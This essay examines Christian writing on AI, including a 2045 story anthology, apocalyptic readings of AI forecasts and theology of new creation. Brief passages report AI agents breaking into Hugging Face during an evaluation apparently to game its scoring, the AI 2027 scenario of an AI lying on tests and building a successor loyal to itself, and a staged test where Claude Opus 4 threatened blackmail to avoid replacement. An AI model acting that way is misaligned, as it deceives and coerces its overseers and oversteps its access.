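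McGrath's contrast also leaves out machines that do harm without being sentient, rebelling or being revered. The British Christian charity CARE quotes a warning from the Center for AI Safety that AI systems could pursue flawed objectives and resist being shut down. Something of this kind had already happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

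Colton Bernasol's *The price of AI’s techno-religious promises*, published in The Christian Century the same month as McGrath's posts, argues that faith in AI harms the environment and workers, which he describes as "being offered up". Bernasol recalls a seminary lecture on the promise of AI at which an audience member said that with AI everybody could become a manager. He heard the remark as a fusion of religion, technology and capitalism.

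Bernasol's column draws attention to people Kruger's essay mostly leaves out. The dangers Kruger describes mainly affect the idolaters themselves, such as the lazy student or the man in love with a chatbot. A worker who loses her job to AI may never have had any faith in it. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of Americans thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024.

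Kruger does mention the destruction AI could cause in the wrong hands, but idolatry need not lie behind such harms. He could argue that executives who put their ultimate trust in technology or profit will take risks with other people's lives, and some probably do. But a manager who thinks AI is overrated may still cut staff because her competitors have, and a careful engineer can give a system the wrong objective. Kruger's own profession offers a plainer case. If a bank's model wrongly turns down a mortgage application, the applicant loses the house even if everyone at the bank regards the model as a mere tool. Testing the model might have caught that error where better theology would not.

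## Stories of 2045: hope set against stories of the end

In his essays, Kruger tells Christians which attitudes to AI they should avoid, but he doesn't describe a good life with it. *Faithful AI: Stories of Hope from 2045*, the anthology he helped to produce, comes closer to describing one. AI and Faith hoped the book would raise "the collective imagination of people of faith" so that they could direct AI towards human flourishing.

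### Four futures and a contest

The anthology's makers wanted to create a version of *AI 2041* (2021) for people of faith. In that book, the AI expert Kai-Fu Lee and the novelist Chen Qiufan combined ten short stories with technical forecasting. The makers began with scenario planning, which describes several plausible futures in detail without predicting which will occur. After studying broad trends, they chose two uncertainties: whether humanity deals with climate change and whether countries cooperate. Combining these gave them four futures. In the best one, countries cooperate and deal with climate change, and in the worst, they do neither. In another, rival countries still manage to deal with climate change, and in the last, friendly countries fail to deal with it.

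The team worked out the politics and social life of each future as well as its technology, paying particular attention to Christianity around the world. They thought their work on Christianity might serve as a template for other religions. That seems doubtful, since a Hindu temple and a Pentecostal church are unlikely to respond to a robot in the same way.

In early 2023 they opened a contest for short stories set in these futures. After AI Theology merged into AI and Faith that autumn, they commissioned experts to write essays in reply to the stories. The project took nearly two years.

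An essay responds to each story in the anthology, so readers don't have to reflect on it alone. This partly makes up for a weakness in the anthology's model, *AI 2041*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination* (Paulus, 2022), a lecture given a year before the contest, criticised that book's optimism. Lee claimed that human qualities such as justice and the capacity to learn "always saved the day" in its stories. Paulus replied that the characters mostly reflect alone, if at all, and have no shared places in which to think about right and wrong. He noticed that the stories had no libraries.

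The anthology probably has eight stories, though AI and Faith gives two figures. Its page for the book describes "eight visions", each with a short essay, which fits the sixteen writers who took part. The notes to a podcast episode, AI and Faith's *Faithful AI Book*, give the number as ten. They call the anthology "a new book project", so they may describe an earlier plan. Someone may also have carried the number over from Lee's subtitle, *Ten Visions for Our Future*.

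Kruger's role is harder to establish. The contest opened while AI Theology was still separate, so as its founder he very probably helped to start the project. AI and Faith's announcement lists no editor, and none of the stories or essays it describes is his. He was a guest in the podcast's first discussion of the book and later hosted episodes on two of the stories. He is best described as one of the anthology's organisers and its most visible advocate, while the stories express other people's views.

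### A kiosk, a pastor and a baby monitor

In Chris Braniff's "Repair Man", a maintenance man who fixes "Jesus kiosks", booths where customers meet a computer-generated Jesus with sounds and smells, discovers that the experience could be much more than entertainment. The story's hope is that God might reach someone through a machine, and its warning is about what else the machine might do to people who believe in it. The two are compatible, because a real experience of God in a kiosk would not show that anything the avatar said was true.

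Kruger discussed the story with Braniff and Shanen Boettcher, a former Microsoft manager who wrote his doctoral thesis on AI and religious knowledge. According to AI and Faith, they talked about authority, digital spirituality and the limits of "big tech religion". This suggests that Kruger cared about who runs the kiosk, which would fit his 2023 warning about commercial agents, though the list of topics doesn't show what he concluded. Such products already exist. AI and Faith's directory, *Meet the Experts*, includes Scott Lyon, whose company Solace sells "AI spiritual agents and virtual faith spaces".

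In Peter Rothe's "Project Grace", a system close to AGI has an existential crisis and a burned-out pastor comes to its aid. The story offers hope that a pastor's work still matters and may even extend to machines. Its less obvious warning is that somebody has built a thing that can despair, and presumably owes it something. Kruger had set aside the question of whether AI is aware of itself, but this story depends on the answer, because the pastor can comfort the system only if it feels something.

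Whitney Whitener's "Nanny" is the most ordinary of the three stories. A single mother relies on a voice agent to help her look after her newborn. It gives her practical support and company, but it also makes her uneasy. Kruger discussed the opportunities and dangers of such parenting with Whitener and Brian Sigmon, another AI and Faith advisor. An agent like this could help a parent who is alone with a crying baby at three in the morning. The danger is that a mother with a good machine may stop asking her sister or her neighbours for help. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up ChatGPT started asking their friends things again. A churchgoing reader might also wonder why nobody from a congregation was bringing the mother meals.

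Julian Dreiman contributed a story about an indigenous man looking for community in a Chile saturated with AI. All four stories are about personal troubles, not an AI that takes power. The characters are lonely, tired or unsure what to believe, and the machines they live with make this better or worse.

### Forecasts in the shape of scripture

Most famous stories about AI are on a larger scale. An apocalyptic AI narrative resembles a religious account of the end, with upheaval followed by destruction or paradise. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, described the pattern in a 2008 article and a 2010 book. He studied popular books by writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil and found the main elements of ancient Jewish and Christian end-times texts. In both, the present world is badly wrong, a perfect one is coming soon, and people will need new bodies to live in it. For Moravec and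 Kurzweil, the new body is a machine with a human mind copied into it. Geraci concluded that such visions "come directly from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic theology", a line that Paulus quotes with approval.

The resemblance is real but easy to overstate. Hill mentions that Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto uses the word "believe" 113 times and that someone compared it to the Nicene Creed, but this is a fact about Andreessen's style. Any account of a great change will also have a bad time before it and a better one after, whether or not it is religious.

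People may also read a religious pattern into AI themselves. In an interview with Farsight, an editor of *The Cambridge Companion to Religion and AI* describes later work in which Geraci and Steven Kaplan met people who fit AI into Hindu accounts of the ages, which don't come from the Book of Revelation. In these accounts, the world is in its last age, the Kali Yuga, and awaits Kalki, the final incarnation of Vishnu, who will restore it.

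Geraci's thesis was mostly about promises, but Thelot (2026) applies it to warnings in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. Thelot describes six stages of an end-times story: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, job losses are the trials, misaligned superintelligence is the threat, and the researcher who solves alignment is the rescuer. Thelot infers from this match that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

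That inference fails because the six stages combine the beliefs of people who disagree with each other. The prophecy that AI will free us from our bodies comes from enthusiasts, while the warnings of extinction come largely from people who want to stop or slow them. Someone who thinks a misaligned system will kill everyone doesn't expect paradise afterwards. Thelot describes the catastrophe as "not only inevitable but necessary", but people wouldn't campaign against it if they believed that.

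Even a perfect match with a religious story would not change the evidence. A cardiologist who tells a patient to change his life or die is also telling a story of sin, judgement and repentance, but the way to check whether she is right is to examine his arteries. Thelot makes a better argument by citing a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. So many failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates. They are weaker evidence against danger in general, because most of the predictions were religious and not based on measurements, and nobody would have survived to add a correct one.

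The comparison with end-times texts works better against the promises made about AI. Those texts are about judgement as well as catastrophe, so Thelot asks who gets to be saved. Leaders of AI companies talk about all of humanity, but uploaded minds and homes on other planets would go first, and perhaps only, to those who could pay. "Nanny" is a useful contrast because its main character is a single mother who needs help this week.

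### Choosing between futures

Scenario planning suits Kruger's belief that Christians should help direct AI, because readers can compare four futures, ask what would lead to each, and work for one, whereas a single foretold end leaves them little to do except prepare for it. But the anthology's futures differ in climate and diplomacy, which few readers can influence, so the choices left to them are mostly about how to live with AI once it has arrived. AI and Faith also weakens the method by calling the book "a blueprint", since a blueprint sets out a single plan.

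Christian end-times texts can be less fixed than this contrast implies. Paulus reads Revelation as a letter to seven churches about the cities they already lived in. Every real city contains both Babylon, the violent and exploitative city, and the New Jerusalem, the city of God, and John wants his readers to move their effort from Babylon to the New Jerusalem. On this reading, God has settled how history ends, but people still choose what to serve in the meantime.

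### What kind of hope

Optimism is an expectation that things will turn out well, and events can prove it wrong. Christian hope is trust that God will keep his promises, including the promise of a new creation, and it can last even when things turn out badly. An article from ST Network, an Australian Christian publisher, explains the difference by quoting Václav Havel, the Czech president and former dissident, who described hope as the certainty that something makes sense "regardless of how it turns out". The article gives the example of Christians who stayed faithful in prison or when facing execution.

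The anthology doesn't clearly support either of these. AI and Faith's announcement contains "cautionary tales of what could go wrong", so it isn't simply optimistic. But the hoped-for future is one that people could build by 2045, in which faith and technology coexist well, and the announcement doesn't mention the resurrection or any promise of God. This is hope in the everyday sense, a wish for a good outcome combined with a belief that effort could bring it about. "Project Grace" may come closest to the religious sense, given its title. The announcement's text twice gives the book's name as *Stories from 2045*, without "hope", so perhaps the word was a late addition.

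A hopeful story doesn't have to express optimism. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, ran its own contest for positive visions of 2045 with AGI. On the institute's podcast, one contributor said it was "extremely contrived" that AGI arrived so fast in their story and people still handled it well enough to survive. They expected humanity to survive because AGI would come more slowly. The anthology would be more useful if its authors had been as frank about how likely their stories were.

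### Whether AI has a place in the new creation

Other Christians have taken up the religious hope more directly and asked whether it includes AI. Paulus's lecture is partly a reply to Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian. Ellul thought the city, the greatest work of human technology, was a rebellion that God would destroy and replace. He wrote, "There is no continuity" between the city and the new creation. Paulus points to the end of Revelation, where the rulers of the earth bring "the glory and the honor of the nations" into the New Jerusalem. Skilled trades were essential to ancient cities, so he thinks the gifts would include some products of those trades. In his view, God will condemn technologies that serve exploitation and may take up others, including AI.

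Paulus also holds that the new creation began with the resurrection of Jesus, so AI could take part in it now. In his shorter essay, he finds support for this in Hugh of St Victor, a twelfth-century theologian who distinguished the work of God, the work of nature and the work of human makers, which often deforms what God formed. Christ's work can transform all of it, so human tools have a constructive part in the new creation without causing it.

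Derek Schuurman, a computer scientist at Calvin University, is more cautious in Christianity Today's *AI Won't Get Us to Heaven* (2025). Every year he asks his final-year students whether there will be harps in heaven, and whether there will be computers. Many say yes to harps but are much less sure about computers. Schuurman thinks this is inconsistent, because people made both out of possibilities that God put into creation. He cites the ships of Tarshish in Isaiah 60, pagan trading vessels that end up serving God. But he insists that God alone builds the new creation, including the New Jerusalem.

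Paulus and Schuurman both think AI may be part of the new creation but cannot bring anyone there. They differ over its role before then. Paulus hopes AI itself may take part in transforming the world. Schuurman thinks God calls people to do that work, and that AI is one of the things they should help renew.

Schuurman admits that he is speculating. His argument would also allow many technologies to survive, and he wonders about aircraft carriers and drones. Another passage in Isaiah, in which the nations beat their swords into ploughshares, suggests a better answer for those, which is that some inventions may survive only as raw material. Paulus can sort good technologies from bad more easily because he proposes a scorecard for whether an AI system helps people to reflect, act together, gain knowledge, pursue justice and correct its failures. An atheist could use the same scorecard, though,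 so his theology provides a reason to judge AI more than a standard for judging it. These are the views of Paulus and Schuurman, not those of Kruger, whose signed essays are about how people should treat AI now.

### The test of *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which the central danger is loss of human control. A fictional American company builds an AI that lies to score better on tests. This AI then designs its successor to serve the older AI's interests instead of following the company's rules. Staff catch it, someone leaks a memo, and a committee must decide whether to slow down or race a Chinese rival. If they race, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. If they slow down, people survive and settle the solar system, under a world government that the United States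 dominates.

ST Network summarizes the scenario at length and calls both endings "deeply pessimistic". That is harsh on the ending in which humanity survives, though ST Network reasonably objects to one country holding so much power. It responds with the hope described above and encourages generosity and kindness as small acts of loyalty to God's plan to restore the world. This may well help a frightened reader, but it would not help the committee find out whether the AI is lying.

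The article also reassures readers that Kokotajlo had pushed his date back to the 2030s, but this is outdated. In November 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, sharply shortened its forecasts in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update". Everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

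To answer this, a critic would have to show that the estimate is wrong, or that faster research at one company won't lead where the group expects, rather than just call it apocalyptic. Some Christian writers do discuss the evidence. The Gospel Coalition warns readers that the people predicting doom are "not just cranks and crackpots", and cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of extinction in the coming decades, which it compares to a man's lifetime risk of sudden cardiac arrest. CARE considers safety tests, including one in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and threatened to reveal his affair. Testers staged the situation and invented the affair, so the result is evidence of what a model may do but not of how often it would, and people can argue about how much weight to give it.

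The anthology looks dated beside the new forecasts, because a system close to AGI is still a novelty in "Project Grace", which is set in 2045. AI and Faith would reply that it was "not attempting" to predict the future exactly. That is a good enough defence of the dates, since the lesson about dependence in "Nanny" would be just as true in 2027.

The defence doesn't cover what the scenarios leave out. People use scenario planning to prepare for possibilities they might otherwise overlook, so a hospital that left fire out of its scenarios couldn't excuse itself by saying it hadn't predicted one. Neither of the anthology's two axes is about whether people keep control of AI. By contrast, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns in its own set of AI futures that humanity risks losing control of powerful systems, and that commercial pressure and rivalry between countries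 make this more likely. The anthology's axis of cooperation is therefore indirectly relevant, and a contestant could have set a story about losing control in either of the futures where countries don't cooperate, but the framework didn't prompt anyone to.

Kruger seems to have made no public statement about *AI 2027*, and no dated statement about AI and religion from 2025 or 2026. The podcast notes about the anthology are undated, and his 2026 conference profiles are about banking. He may have changed his mind about how soon powerful AI will come, as many people have, or he may think the forecasters are wrong.
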